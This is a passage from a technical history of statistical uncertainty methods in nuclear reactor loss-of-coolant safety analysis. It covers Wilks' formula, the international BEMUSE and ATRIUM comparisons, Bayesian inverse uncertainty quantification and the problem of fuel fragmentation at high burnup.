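The derivation assumes that the output varies continuously, but it does not depend on the shape of the output's distribution or on the number of inputs. However many inputs the analyst varies, each run produces one temperature, which has a 0.95 chance of lying below T₉₅. Pál and Makai (2002), in *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems*, make this explicit by treating the code as a black box that turns random inputs into random outputs. Engineers who verify control systems by simulation use the same formula.

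A response surface, by contrast, needs more code runs as the number of inputs grows. The quadratic formula of the CSAU type has 36 coefficients for seven inputs and would have 2,556 for seventy, and the analyst needs at least as many code runs as coefficients. Random sampling takes 59 runs whether there are seven inputs or seventy.

Each extra input still adds work, because somebody has to justify its distribution. Kovtonyuk, Petruzzi and D'Auria (2011), in *Error Sources Considered in the "UMAE Driven" CIAU Methodology*, note that a plant model can contain up to about 100,000 input values, of which analysts treat several tens as uncertain. Experts therefore still select inputs, as they did for CSAU's ranking table, but the selection is less severe.

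Wilks' formula requires simple random sampling. Latin hypercube sampling, a popular technique that spreads the sample evenly over each input's range, usually gives more precise estimates from the same number of runs. But its runs are not independent, and Mendizábal Sanz warns against using it with the formula.

In a 95/95 statement, the 95% probability refers to the range of possible accidents, and the 95% confidence refers to chance variation from sampling. The 1988 rule did not mention confidence, and Regulatory Guide 1.157 set no level for it. This hardly mattered in the CSAU demonstration, because 50,000 draws from a formula leave little sampling error. When analysts began to rely on a few dozen runs of the code, regulators started to require a stated confidence as well.

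### How noisy the answer is

The largest of 59 random results varies from one sample to the next, but it usually falls high in the distribution. The 59 results divide the distribution into 60 slices, each holding on average one sixtieth of the probability, so the largest result lies on average at 59/60, or the 98.3rd percentile. The chance that it exceeds the 99th percentile is 1 − 0.99⁵⁹, about 45%.

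An analyst can reduce this overshoot by making more runs and discarding the highest results. With 93 runs, the second largest result gives a 95/95 statement, because the chance that at most one of 93 runs lands above T₉₅ is just under 5%. With 124 runs the third largest will do. Mendizábal Sanz gives the effect:

| Runs | Result that counts | Its average percentile | Chance that it exceeds the 99th percentile |
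|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | Largest | 98.3 | 45% |
| 93 | Second largest | 97.9 | 24% |
| 124 | Third largest | 97.6 | 13% |
| 153 | Fourth largest | 97.4 | 7% |
| 181 | Fifth largest | 97.3 | 4% |

Suppose that a code's possible peak temperatures for a hypothetical plant follow a bell curve with a mean of 1,500°F and a standard deviation of 150°F. The true 95th percentile is 1,747°F. The highest of 59 results will be above 1,840°F half the time, and above 1,970°F one time in twenty. Two honest teams using the same code and distributions could easily report figures 100°F apart. With 181 runs, where the fifth-highest result is reported, the median reported figure drops from 1,840°F to about 1,790°F.

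In every row the chance of reporting a figure below T₉₅ is just under 5%. More runs therefore don't make the 95/95 statement any surer, but they do lower the typical reported temperature, which helps an owner whose plant is close to the limit. A regulator may not mind a reported temperature above T₉₅, since it adds margin. Extra runs help only if they reach the next threshold. An analyst who makes 76 runs must still use the largest result, and its chance of exceeding the 99th percentile rises to 53%.

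One can instead assume that the results follow a bell curve. With 59 runs, the 95/95 limit is the sample mean plus 2.02 standard deviations, which would typically be about 1,800°F for the invented plant. The gain over Wilks' method disappears if the assumption is wrong, and Mendizábal Sanz would keep to Wilks' method unless there is strong evidence that the results follow a bell curve.

### Why nobody may draw again until the plant passes

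Sampling noise often makes a good plant fail. Suppose 99% of a plant's possible results lie below the legal limit, more than the 95% the standard requires. There is still a 45% chance that at least one of 59 runs exceeds the limit and the plant fails. If the share is 97%, the chance of failing is 83%. The owner of such a plant will be tempted to blame bad luck and draw another sample.

But a second draw also gives an inadequate plant another chance to pass. A plant with barely less than 95% of its results below the limit falls just short of the standard, yet it passes a single 59-run test about 5% of the time, the error rate that the regulator has agreed to accept. If its owner may draw up to fourteen samples and submit the best one, it passes about 50% of the time. Mendizábal Sanz says outright that trying another sample invalidates the analysis.

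A less obvious form of the same mistake is to make 59 runs, find one above the limit, add 34 more, and use the second largest of the 93 results. Using the second largest of 93 is valid by itself, but the plant has now had two ways to pass. For the same borderline plant, the chance of a wrong approval is 4.8% from the first stage plus 2.6% from the second, or about 7.5% in total. The analyst has to choose the number of runs, and which result to compare with the limit, before the first run.

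Regulators can check to some extent that an analyst has not picked a favourable sample. Computers generate "random" numbers from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sample. An analyst could in principle try many seeds in private and submit the most favourable sample. Mendizábal Sanz suggests that the regulator either prescribe the seed or verify that an automatic process outside the analyst's control chose it.

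The test is much harder to cheat when a plant is badly deficient. If only 90% of the results meet the limit, the chance that 59 runs all pass is 0.2%, and the chance that at least one of twenty such attempts succeeds is about 4%.

### The dispute over several criteria

The US rule limits the temperature, the local oxidation and the hydrogen, and one run of the code can supply values for all three. Whether 59 runs are still enough with three limits became a "very controversial international discussion", in Glaeser's words.

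Pál and Makai started from the danger of testing each output separately. Suppose that 4% of the possible accidents exceed the temperature limit and 4% exceed the oxidation limit. Each limit is met in 96% of accidents, which satisfies the 95% standard. If the two groups of accidents do not overlap, 8% exceed one of the limits and only 92% comply with both. If the same accidents exceed both limits, 96% comply. The analyst does not know beforehand how the outputs depend on one another, so separate tests can lead to a false conclusion about safety. Pál and Makai developed the argument further with Attila Guba in 2003.

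One remedy goes back to Abraham Wald, who extended Wilks' method to several outputs in 1943. The analyst takes the highest temperature in the sample as the first upper bound and removes the run that produced it. The analyst then takes the highest oxidation among the remaining runs as the second bound, removes that run, and continues in the same way for any other outputs. The bounds then hold jointly at the 95/95 level. The sample has to be larger because each output removes one run. Two outputs need 93 runs and three need 124, the same numbers as when the second or third largest value of a single output serves as its bound.

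Glaeser reports GRS's objections to this remedy. The bounds depend on the order in which the analyst takes the outputs, so the result is not unique. The remedy also requires considerably more runs, which GRS considers unnecessary in most cases. GRS statistician Bernard Krzykacz-Hausmann proposed checking only whether each run meets all the limits. If fewer than 95% of the possible accidents met them all, the chance that all 59 of 59 runs would do so would be below 5%. The derivation is the same as before and does not depend on the number of criteria.

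Mendizábal Sanz reaches the same number by a different method, which divides each output by its limit and keeps the largest ratio from each run. For example, a run that reaches 1,760°F, with a limit of 2,200°F, and 8.5% oxidation, with a limit of 17%, has ratios of 0.8 and 0.5, so it counts as 0.8. Each run then has a single output, so Wilks' formula applies, and the plant passes if the largest value in 59 runs is below 1.

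The GRS argument is sound for the regulator's question of whether the plant complies with all the criteria. Pál and Makai also recommended a test of this kind, the sign test, so the two sides were closer than the tone of the debate suggests. Wald's larger sample also provides a separate and generally tighter upper value for each quantity, but an owner who only needs a yes or no can use the smaller sample.

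If different teams or codes calculate the criteria, no single run can show whether an accident meets all of them, so the 59-run argument fails. Each criterion must meet a stricter standard to keep the combined errors within 5%. Each calculation needs 146 runs with two criteria and 244 with three.

### From the method to the licence

Westinghouse's first approved realistic method still used response surfaces. The company built it on WCOBRA/TRAC, its own version of a code developed for the NRC, and described the method in a five-volume report. Fineman, Atwood and colleagues at the Idaho laboratory reviewed it for the NRC in *Technical Evaluation Report Westinghouse Code Qualification Document* (1996) and recommended approval, with restrictions, for plants with three or four loops and emergency injection into the cold legs.

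The reviewers gave a chapter to compensating errors, which are faults in a code that cancel each other in a test but may not in a plant. Westinghouse had looked for them in tests of individual heat transfer processes, in LOFT tests L2-3 and L2-5, and in tests at the large Japanese core facilities. Random sampling would not find such errors, because it shows only how the code's output varies.

In June 2003 Westinghouse submitted a successor called ASTRUM, for "automated statistical treatment of uncertainty method". The NRC approved it on 5 November 2004 and gave its reasons in *Final Safety Evaluation for WCAP-16009-P, Revision 0* (2004). ASTRUM used essentially the same code but replaced the response surface with randomly sampled runs of the code. The NRC went through all 14 steps of CSAU again, but for most of them it could rely on its earlier review of the code.

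CSAU and Westinghouse's earlier method treated some effects separately and added corrections at the end. In ASTRUM, each run simulates one accident from start to finish with all the uncertainties included, so the NRC accepted the result without such corrections. The NRC also judged the 95th percentile high enough, because the analysis already assumes a large break and the failure of a piece of safety equipment.

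Framatome ANP, a competing reactor supplier that later became AREVA NP, had its sampling method approved in 2003 and published the approved version that April as *Realistic Large Break LOCA Methodology for Pressurized Water Reactors* (2003). The method also follows the CSAU framework, according to O'Dell and Martin's *Development Considerations of AREVA NP Inc.'s Realistic LBLOCA Analysis Methodology* (2008).

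Realistic calculations gave plant owners room to raise power. Glaeser reports that in the United States these calculations revealed significant margins to the temperature limit, and that many utilities then applied to increase their plants' output. Higher output makes the fuel hotter, which uses up some of the margin. Glaeser observes that plants are approaching the licensing limits again, mainly because of these increases, and that regulators are therefore looking more closely at how analysts perform the calculations. When margins are thin, 50°F of sampling noise is worth removing. In *FULL SPECTRUM LOCA Methodology*, Westinghouse promotes its current method partly by saying that larger samples improve the margin.

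By 2010 about seven countries used best-estimate calculations with uncertainty analysis in licensing. The United States, South Korea, Spain and Lithuania used Wilks-type sampling methods, while the Netherlands used another statistical method. Argentina and Brazil used methods based on output errors, and Brazil also used a statistical one. Germany, where GRS had developed its method, was still preparing to use it in licensing. Many countries accepted a realistic code with pessimistic plant conditions and no uncertainty analysis, which the IAEA calls the combined approach.

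A GRS analysis of a 1,300 MW (electric) German plant tested that combined approach. For a complete break of a cold leg, GRS calculated the 95/95 limit on the cladding temperature at every moment of the accident. It then ran the same code, ATHLET, once with default model settings and pessimistic values for five quantities: reactor power, decay heat, the gap between fuel pellet and cladding, the pellet's conductivity and the temperature of the accumulator water.

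The single pessimistic run gave a higher peak than the 95/95 limit, largely because the gap and the conductivity have such a strong effect. For part of the accident, however, its temperature was below the limit, so the pessimistic plant conditions did not cover the uncertainty of the code's models throughout. This doesn't undermine the legal criterion, which concerns the peak, but it weakens the general claim that pessimistic inputs cover errors in the models.

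### Extrapolating measured errors instead

All these methods start from input errors, so they depend on experts to choose the ranges. Researchers at the University of Pisa started instead from the errors a code makes when it predicts experiments.

Bovalini, D'Auria and Galassi (1993) compared calculations from the RELAP5 code with three groups of tests in facilities of different sizes. Two groups simulated small breaks, one in a boiling water reactor and one in a pressurised water reactor. The third concerned natural circulation, in which water flows through the circuit without pumps because hot water is lighter than cold. They used the differences to derive the range of error to expect when the code predicts the behaviour of a full-size plant.

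This work led to the Uncertainty Method based on Accuracy Extrapolation (UMAE). Its central assumption is that the ratio between calculated and measured values varies randomly but does not depend on the size of the facility. According to Kovtonyuk and colleagues, the analyst must have relevant tests, mostly from integral facilities, and the code must reproduce them well enough. The analyst must then model the plant by the same rules as the facilities and show that the calculated accident in the plant is consistent with the measured one in a test. If these conditions hold, the analyst can apply the measured errors to the plant.

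The Pisa group then developed the Code with the Capability of Internal Assessment of Uncertainty (CIAU), which stores the errors in tables so that the code can attach an uncertainty band to its own result. The user does not have to choose input distributions or make dozens of runs.

This approach has an advantage over sampling the inputs, which cannot reveal a process that the code leaves out. A measured error includes the effect of everything wrong with the code, including omitted processes, as long as they took place in the test.

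The weakness is the assumption about scale. TRAC's error in the downcomer tests changed sign between the smaller scales and full scale, so the error measured in a small facility would have been a misleading guide to the error in the plant. The Pisa data of 1993 came from slower events, without the violent flow around the downcomer that follows a large break, so the assumption may be safer there.

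The NRC raised similar objections when Siemens sought US approval for an output-error method it had used for the Brazilian plant Angra 2. According to Glaeser's summary, the NRC objected that errors within the code might cancel out in the tests, that integral tests distort scale and time, and that the result depends on which tests the analyst selects. It asked for a calculation that followed the uncertainties from the inputs to the outputs. Glaeser works for the organisation behind the rival method, but the objections are the regulator's, and the TRAC comparison supports the one about scale. Kovtonyuk and colleagues, who defend the output-error approach, acknowledge that industry has used it in only a few cases.

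Pisa and GRS later proposed combining their methods. Experts would apply the GRS method to many kinds of accident in advance and store the resulting uncertainties in CIAU-type tables. Glaeser considers this the more practical direction for research, but filling the tables would take a lot of work.

### What the 95/95 statement covers

In the notation of the Spanish book, sampling produces a 95/95 statement about the code's result, M(X, C), for inputs that follow the assumed distributions. The statement does not cover the real outcome, Y(true), which also depends on the code's remaining error, D. An analyst who knows of a remaining error has to add it to the calculation separately, as another uncertain input or as a correction.

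Pál and Makai sort the numbers in a model into inputs, which the analyst varies, and latent data, which the analyst treats as fixed for the time being although they may be uncertain. Deciding which is which is a matter of engineering judgement. Because latent data are held fixed, their uncertainty adds nothing to the spread of the results.

The input ranges matter just as much. If the experts chose ranges for the invented plant that were too narrow, and the standard deviation should have been 200°F instead of 150°F, the real 95th percentile is 1,829°F, not 1,747°F. The largest of 59 runs will be above 1,829°F only 57% of the time, though the licensing document will still give the confidence as 95%.

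More runs make this worse. With an enormous sample, the analyst would report almost exactly 1,747°F, but only 89% of real outcomes stay below that temperature. The small sample's overshoot had offset part of the experts' mistake. Larger samples remove this margin along with the noise, so the quality of the input ranges matters more. Glaeser holds that these ranges influence the result much more than the choice of statistical procedure does, and different teams have chosen quite different ranges for the same accident.

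If the code has no model of some process, every run leaves that process out, whether the analyst makes 59 runs or 59,000. The CSAU group could add 18°F for dissolved nitrogen because it knew TRAC had no model of it. Analysts can't correct for a process that nobody has thought of, and the 95/95 figure looks the same as it would if the code were complete.

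## What happened when many teams quantified the same uncertainty, from 2004

A licensing document gives one team's estimate of the uncertainty, usually worked out with one code. From January 2004 to September 2010, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) ran a programme called BEMUSE (Best Estimate Methods, Uncertainty and Sensitivity Evaluation), in which many teams analysed the same accident and compared their estimates. *Main Results of the OECD Best Estimate Methods, Uncertainty and Sensitivity Evaluation* (Glaeser, D'Auria and colleagues, 2011) reports the findings.

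Fourteen teams from ten countries took part, though not all in every phase. They came from research institutes, universities, regulators' technical organisations and a Russian reactor designer, and used six system codes, including RELAP5, TRACE, CATHARE and ATHLET. In the first of six phases, the teams described their uncertainty methods. They then calculated the LOFT test L2-5 (the large break with the pumps switched off) and put an uncertainty band around the result. They repeated both steps for Zion, a full-size plant, and GRS led the closing report. Almost all the teams sampled their inputs at random and used Wilks' formula. Only the University of Pisa used its own method, CIAU, which extrapolates the errors measured in experiments.

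### Ten bands around one measurement

Ten teams calculated uncertainty bands for the LOFT test, each choosing its own uncertain inputs and their ranges. The upper end of each band was a 95/95 limit and the lower end was the corresponding lower limit, so a band should contain about 90% or more of the results that the code could produce.

| Quantity in test L2-5 | Narrowest and widest band | Bands that contained the measured value |
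|---|---|---|
| First peak in cladding temperature | 248°F and 848°F (138 and 471 K) | 9 of 10 |
| Second peak in cladding temperature | 229°F and 1,078°F (127 and 599 K) | 9 of 10 |
| Time at which the accumulators open | 0.7 and 15.5 seconds | 6 of 10 |
| Time at which the whole core has quenched | 10 and more than 78 seconds | 10 of 10 |

In total, 34 of the 40 bands (85%) contained the measurement, which is not far from the intended share. But this figure overstates how well the methods predict, because the LOFT operators had run the test in 1982 and the teams knew the outcome. It is also weak evidence of how often such bands would be right in general, since all 40 concern a single experiment.

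The widths of the bands are more informative than how many contained the measured value. Two of the teams, from the Technical University of Catalonia (UPC) in Spain and the Korean regulator's institute KINS, used the same version of RELAP5, but KINS had the widest band for the first peak and UPC had the third narrowest. UPC's was the only band that missed the measured temperature, because its central calculation was the hottest of the ten and its band was too narrow to reach down to the measurement. KINS traced the low end of its band to a single input, the upper limit it had set for how well heat crosses the gap between pellet and tube.

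An overestimate like UPC's does no harm in a licence application, but the miss on the second peak was in the dangerous direction. The Swiss institute PSI calculated too low a central value and allowed very little above it, so the real cladding became hotter than PSI's 95/95 limit. Four teams also predicted that the accumulators would open too early, and their uncertainty bands ended before the accumulators actually opened.

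The upper ends of the bands, which matter for licensing, differed by up to 270°F (150 K) for the first peak and 360°F (200 K) for the second.

### Fourteen bands for one power station

UPC and Pisa supplied a common description of the Zion plant. Because the LOFT bands had varied so much, three of the teams drew up a list of 20 uncertain inputs, with a range and a distribution for each. For instance, reactor power could vary by 2%, decay heat by 8%, and the conductivity of the fuel pellets by 10%, or by 20% at very high temperatures. The organisers strongly recommended the list, but some teams used only part of it.

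The central calculations were closer together than they had been for LOFT. Their peak cladding temperatures ranged from 1,673°F (912°C) to 1,927°F (1,053°C), a difference of 254°F. After the teams added uncertainties, all fourteen bands overlapped only between 1,738°F and 1,769°F, a range of 31°F (17 K).

This overlap is a strict measure, since one narrow band in the wrong place can shrink it. Three teams had produced bands that were too narrow because they varied only the inputs on the common list and left out the uncertainty of the code's own formulas. But nobody could say which of the fourteen bands was best, because there is no measured value for a pipe break at Zion.

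The teams agreed more on which inputs affect the temperature most. Pellet conductivity, containment pressure, decay heat, and two properties of the heat transfer from the tubes ranked high. Pellet conductivity was also one of the seven parameters in the CSAU demonstration.

### Expert judgement and the user effect

Engineers had long known that two people using the same code on the same problem get different answers, which they call the user effect. Pourgol-Mohamad, Modarres and Mosleh list some of the choices that cause it in *An Integrated Approach for Characterization of Uncertainty*. The user decides how many cells to divide the plant into and how large to make them, which formula the code uses for flow through the break, how much pressure the flow loses in pipes and valves, and how long the time steps may be.

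BEMUSE showed a user effect in the uncertainty as well, which Glaeser and colleagues call the programme's most outstanding result. They attribute it mainly to teams using different input ranges with the same sampling methods. Some teams set ranges that were too narrow for important inputs, basing them on expert judgement instead of enough experience comparing the code with experiments.

Analysts must also decide how to treat runs that fail. A code sometimes stops before the end of the simulated accident, and the runs that crash may be the ones with the hottest fuel, so dropping them from the sample could make the plant look safer. Glaeser and colleagues advise making more runs and assuming that the failed ones gave the highest temperatures.

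They still considered the methods mature enough for licensing. They argued that fourteen calculations cannot be expected to give the same temperature and the same uncertainty band, and that people with different experience will reasonably arrive at different ones. They added, correctly, that conservative calculations also vary with the user. But Appendix K leaves fewer choices open, and disagreement is harder to excuse in a method meant to estimate the size of the uncertainty. The programme itself recommended finding a better way to set the input ranges.

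### Deriving the ranges from experiments

The follow-up was PREMIUM (Post-BEMUSE Reflood Models Input Uncertainty Methods), which ran from 2012 to 2015 with sixteen institutions from eleven countries. *A Comprehensive Survey of Inverse Uncertainty Quantification of Physical Model Parameters* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2021) explains that the people who develop a heat-transfer formula know how accurate it is in their own experiment, but users of a system code don't know how accurate it is when the code applies it under other conditions. Inverse uncertainty quantification tries to estimate this accuracy by working backwards from measured results to the range of parameter values that could explain them.

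PREMIUM's teams derived their uncertainty ranges for reflood from a German series of experiments, FEBA, and then used them to predict a French series, PERICLES, without knowing the measurements. The ranges varied widely among the codes and methods. Wu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the lack of an agreed procedure.

In *Development of Methodology for Evaluation of Uncertainties*, Kovtonyuk (2014), one of the participants, derived ranges from FEBA for RELAP5 and CATHARE and tested them on PERICLES and on a third facility, ACHILLES. Most of the resulting bands reached the measured peak temperature, but not all. Kovtonyuk concludes that the method does not depend on the code, the geometry or the test conditions, which is a generous reading given the exceptions. The method gives only the ends of each range and no probability distribution inside it, so an analyst who wants to sample has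 to assume one.

### Bayes' rule and two ways to become overconfident

Wu and colleagues sort the available methods into three families. Empirical methods adjust the ranges by trial and error until the calculated bands cover enough of the data. Frequentist methods look for the parameter values, or the distribution of values, that make the data most likely. Bayesian methods start from a prior distribution, which expresses what the analyst believed before the experiment, and update it with Bayes' rule:

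p(θ | data) ∝ p(data | θ) × p(θ)

Here θ is the parameter. Each value's new probability is proportional to its old probability times how well that value predicts the measurements.

In an invented example, a multiplier on the heat transfer from the tubes might be 0.8, 1.0 or 1.2, each equally likely beforehand. The code predicts a cladding temperature of 1,460°F, 1,400°F or 1,350°F for the three values. A thermocouple reads 1,400°F, and the analyst expects errors with a standard deviation of 50°F. Bayes' rule then gives the three values probabilities of 23%, 48% and 29%. As expected from a single reading, the data favour 1.0 only mildly.

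Suppose the thermocouple keeps reading 1,400°F for another 29 seconds, and the analyst enters all thirty readings as independent evidence. The calculated probability that the multiplier is anything but 1.0 falls to about one in three million. But if the thermocouple was off by 50°F in the first second, it was still off in the thirtieth, so the extra readings add almost no information and don't justify that near certainty.

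The other trap is to confuse an error in a parameter with an error in the model. Wang, Wu and Kozlowski (2023), in *Inverse Uncertainty Quantification by Hierarchical Bayesian Modeling*, write the relation between measurement and code as

measurement = code(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

where x describes the test conditions, ε is the error of the instruments, and δ is the model discrepancy, which comes from missing or wrong physics. It corresponds to D in the Spanish regulator's notation. If the analyst leaves δ out, the inference picks whatever θ gives the best agreement, and the parameter absorbs the fault of the model. Suppose a code ignores the cooling by droplets. Fitting it to a test with many droplets will push the multiplier on steam cooling too high. The code then matches that test very well and predicts too much cooling for a plant where the steam carries fewer droplets.

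No experiment cleanly separates θ from δ, because the instruments record only their combined effect. The analyst has to assume something about the shape or size of δ, which is again a matter of judgement.

*A differentiable PCA–GPR surrogate framework for full-transient Bayesian inverse uncertainty quantification* (Yao, Yee and Lien, 2026) shows the state of the art and both difficulties. The researchers studied NACIE, an Italian test loop about nine metres tall in which roughly a tonne of molten lead-bismuth circulates without pumps. In the test, a heater of about 25 kilowatts ran for about 70 minutes and then shut down. The researchers inferred four parameters: the error in the heater's power, the resistance to flow, the heat lost to the surroundings, and the conductivity of a powder layer in the heat exchanger.

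Bayesian methods need thousands of code runs or more, too many for the full simulation. Yao and colleagues ran it 800 times and used 720 of the runs to build a fast approximation that reduces each simulated history from 10,000 numbers to five. On the other 80 runs, the approximation's average error was below about 2%, and each evaluation took roughly 1/3,000 of the computation. After the update, the predicted bands were narrower and agreed better with the measurements.

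It is less clear how much narrower the bands should be. The record has about 20,000 time steps, and the researchers kept only one in thirty because they knew that using them all would make the bands too narrow. They treated the remaining readings as independent, but a loop that holds a tonne of metal changes little in half a minute, so neighbouring readings probably still repeat much of the same information. The researchers also combined model error, instrument error and the error of the fast approximation into one random term, although a model that is wrong in the same direction throughout the test does not behave like random scatter. One of the four histories they fitted, the flow rate, was not measured directly. The experimenters had calculated it partly from the heater's power, whose error is one of the quantities to be inferred.

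### SAPIUM and ATRIUM

After PREMIUM, the NEA set up the SAPIUM project, which ran from 2017 to 2019, to write down a common procedure. The guidance, NEA's *SAPIUM* (2023), has five elements: specifying the problem, assembling and assessing the experimental data, selecting and assessing the simulation model, inferring the input uncertainties, and validating them. Most of the research had been about the fourth element, the statistical inference.

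The ATRIUM project, which began in December 2021, tested the procedure in practice. Twenty-one institutions from eleven countries took part. Ghione, Sargentini and Damblin of the French atomic energy commission (CEA) report on its first two exercises in *How to quantify uncertainties in thermal-hydraulic simulations for nuclear safety?* (2025).

The first exercise concerned the rate at which water and steam escape through a break. All the teams had the same experiments to choose from, but nearly every team chose a different set. The teams often dropped the tests with short nozzles, which many of the codes predicted poorly. The most common reasons for leaving tests out were that the simulation was not good enough or that using fewer tests saved time. This is worrying because analysts who infer a code's uncertainty only from tests that the code predicts well will underestimate it. CEA had a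 better reason for excluding the shortest nozzles, since it had judged them the least relevant to the accident before looking at how well the code predicted them.

The teams also disagreed about what was uncertain. GRS put a single uncertainty on the flow itself, CEA varied two formulas inside its code, and the Korean institute KAERI varied twelve inputs.

Each team then checked whether its inferred ranges gave bands that covered at least 95% of the measurements. Only hierarchical methods passed. A conventional, single-level method assumes that a parameter has one true value in all the tests. But if the parameter stands in for physics that the code simplifies, the best-fitting value changes from test to test. Suppose it varies around 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2. From 100 tests, a single-level method can estimate the average to within about 0.2/√100 = 0.02, and it reports this as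 the uncertainty. The resulting two-standard-deviation range, 0.96 to 1.04, would include the best value for only about one new test in six. A hierarchical method allows a different value for each test and infers how widely the values are spread, which is what one needs to know about an untested plant.

CEA's hierarchical result shows how large that spread can be. For the formula for how quickly water turns to steam as the pressure drops, the inferred multiplier had a median of 1.4, and 95% of its distribution lay between 0.53 and 3.7. With these ranges, the bands missed only 3 of the 275 tests used to derive the ranges, and none of the tests CEA had set aside for validation.

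In the second exercise, on the cooling of surfaces covered by vapour, the teams disagreed about which experiments resembled the accident. Four teams rated one facility the least representative of those available, and three rated it the most. Ghione and colleagues conclude that expert judgement remains crucial, but that the procedure reduces its role and forces experts to justify their choices.

The last exercise applied the inferred ranges to a test of an intermediate-size break in a large Japanese facility. NEA's *ATRIUM Project spotlights best practices in nuclear thermal-hydraulics uncertainty quantification* reports that the teams discussed the results in November 2025 and that the final report was still in preparation.

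### An accident chapter built on BEPU: Atucha II

While research groups were comparing their uncertainty bands, the owner of Atucha II in Argentina used BEPU for the whole accident chapter of its licence application. *The BEPU (Best Estimate Plus Uncertainty) Challenge in Current Licensing* (D'Auria, Petruzzi and colleagues, 2011) describes this work from the applicant's side. More than thirty scientists from the owner and the University of Pisa worked on the chapter for over two years. It covered 83 events, and they used 17 computer codes and about two dozen models of the plant.

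The reactor is unusual in that heavy water in the fuel channels cools the fuel, while a separate, cooler body of heavy water slows the neutrons. In a large break the coolant boils away but the cooler water stays liquid, so the chain reaction speeds up at first instead of stopping. A system then has to end the surge by injecting boron, which absorbs neutrons.

The applicant classified accidents by frequency and placed a complete break of the largest pipe, with a frequency of less than once in 100,000 years, beyond the design basis. The largest break that had to meet the traditional requirements was a tenth of the pipe's area. The chapter still covered the complete break, but D'Auria and colleagues say that the conservative approach might not have been enough to show that margin remained. The applicant therefore used the realistic method to show that the plant could withstand its worst break,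 whereas earlier applicants had used it to gain margin for more power.

The Argentine regulator was involved before the calculations began. The applicant first submitted a document on whether national rules allowed best-estimate analysis, and the regulator endorsed a report setting out the approach. This approach required the applicant to justify its selection of events, quantify the uncertainty, and demonstrate the quality of the codes, the plant models and the people using them, with numerical thresholds for an acceptable match to experiments. Including the users is a sensible response to the user effect, and few descriptions of the method do so as explicitly.

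D'Auria and colleagues report wide safety margins, but they wrote before the regulator had reviewed the results. They quantified the uncertainty with CIAU, which they say reduces how much the results depend on the user. That claim is hard to check because a second team could not easily have repeated the analysis. Only Pisa had the database of errors that CIAU needs, according to Glaeser and colleagues.

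### The uncertainty of a quantified uncertainty

The teams in BEMUSE were free to choose their inputs, but a reactor vendor's analysts must follow an approved licensing method that fixes the division into cells, the input ranges and the treatment of failed runs. A regulator examines these choices against many experiments. Two analysts at the same company should therefore agree much better than KINS and UPC did. But a repeatable result can still be wrong, and a different vendor may have made different choices.

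More code runs do not help either, because they reduce only the sampling noise. Most of the difference between the teams' upper limits for L2-5 came from the ranges and the central calculations, which stay the same however often the code runs.

How much this matters depends on the plant. The CSAU demonstration ended 628°F below the legal limit, so a disagreement of 360°F would not have changed its conclusion. The old conservative calculation was also subject to user effects, but its pessimistic assumptions raised the calculated temperature in reflood by about 700°F, which could offset them. Owners who used a realistic calculation to raise power gave up part of that protection. If a licence application reports a 95/95 temperature of 2,100°F, the regulator cannot tell from the document whether another competent team would have reported 1,900°F or 2,250°F, which is above the limit. The regulator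 would need a second analysis by people who have not seen the first.

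## Phenomena that were missing from the models, 1980s to 2024

The BEMUSE teams disagreed about processes that their codes contained. If every code omits a process, comparing the teams' results does not reveal the omission. This happened with three effects in reactor fuel. All three grow as fuel ages, and owners began keeping fuel in their reactors far longer than the AEC had expected when it wrote the 1974 rule.

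Engineers measure the age of fuel by its burnup, the energy it has delivered per tonne of uranium. By the mid-1990s, according to a 2008 NRC research letter, power reactors were reaching twice the burnups expected when the rules were written. The usual US licence limit is now 62 gigawatt-days per tonne, averaged along the rod with the highest burnup.

### Fuel that crumbles and escapes

In its 1973 opinion, the AEC explained that it limited temperature and oxidation to keep the cladding intact enough to hold the pellets in their separate rods. It wanted to prevent the tubes from swelling until they blocked the coolant, and the pellets from falling together into a heap. It accepted that some tubes would swell and burst, but expected the pellets to stay inside them. The NRC recounts this in the rule it proposed in July 2026, and adds that nobody knew in 1973 that old fuel could crumble into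 fine fragments. The NRC now puts the threshold for this crumbling at a local burnup of about 55, well above what fuel reached in the early 1970s.

In the early 1980s, experiments at several facilities showed that irradiated pellets could break into small pieces during a loss-of-coolant accident and slide down into the swollen part of the tube. Suppose, for illustration, that a tube's inner diameter grows by 40%. Its cross-section nearly doubles (1.4² = 1.96), and if fragments fill 70% of the space, each centimetre of the swollen part holds about 1.37 times as much fuel as before (0.7 × 1.96) and produces 37% more decay heat.

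If the pellets are assumed to stay in place, the original heat is spread over 40% more surface, so each square centimetre of cladding has 29% less heat to shed. With the fragments included, the reduction is only about 2%, in the part of the cladding that is thinnest and that steam can attack from both sides.

In 1984 the NRC took up the question as Generic Issue 92, "Fuel Crumbling During LOCA". It found that the known conservatisms in Appendix K would more than offset the extra heat in the swollen region. In the early 1990s it gave the issue a low priority, which meant it saw too little reason to reopen the existing analyses. Companies were already developing more realistic, less conservative models, and the NRC expected those models to account for crumbling and movement explicitly. It dropped the issue in 1995.

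That was a reasonable way to treat one effect under two methods, because the moved fuel added heat and Appendix K calculations overstated temperatures by hundreds of degrees. But this reasoning depended on the fuel staying in the tube.

According to the NRC, no research before 2006 had led anyone to expect fuel to escape through the burst. But experts had already considered the possibility. *Implications From The Phenomenon Identification and Ranking Tables* (Meyer, 2001) describes how an international group of fuel experts ranked phenomena for three types of accident by their bearing on cladding damage and fuel dispersal. There had not yet been a loss-of-coolant test in which much fuel escaped.

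In 2006, rods with burnups of up to 64 lost about one pellet's worth of fuel in tests at Argonne National Laboratory, a loss that researchers did not consider significant. In April of that year, the Halden research reactor in Norway tested a piece of rod with a burnup of 91.5. A large amount of fuel escaped, some of it from above the opening, and more than 40% of the fuel in the specimen had turned nearly to powder.

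The Halden specimen was far beyond any licensed burnup. In 2008 the NRC's research office judged that the limit of 62 was "probably low enough to prevent significant fuel loss during a LOCA". In 2015 the staff saw "no imminent safety concern" for operating reactors. These judgements look weaker now, because the threshold of 55 applies at any point in a rod, so part of a rod can exceed it while the rod's average is still below 62. Owners also plan to ask for limits above 62.

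In December 2021, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission summarised research showing that the crumbling, movement and escape of fuel are all correlated with burnup. The staff also drew conservative boundaries around the test data, which analysts can use to estimate how much fuel might escape. They did not address how the escaped fuel would behave in the coolant, which depends on how particles travel through a core with swollen tubes and rapidly changing flows.

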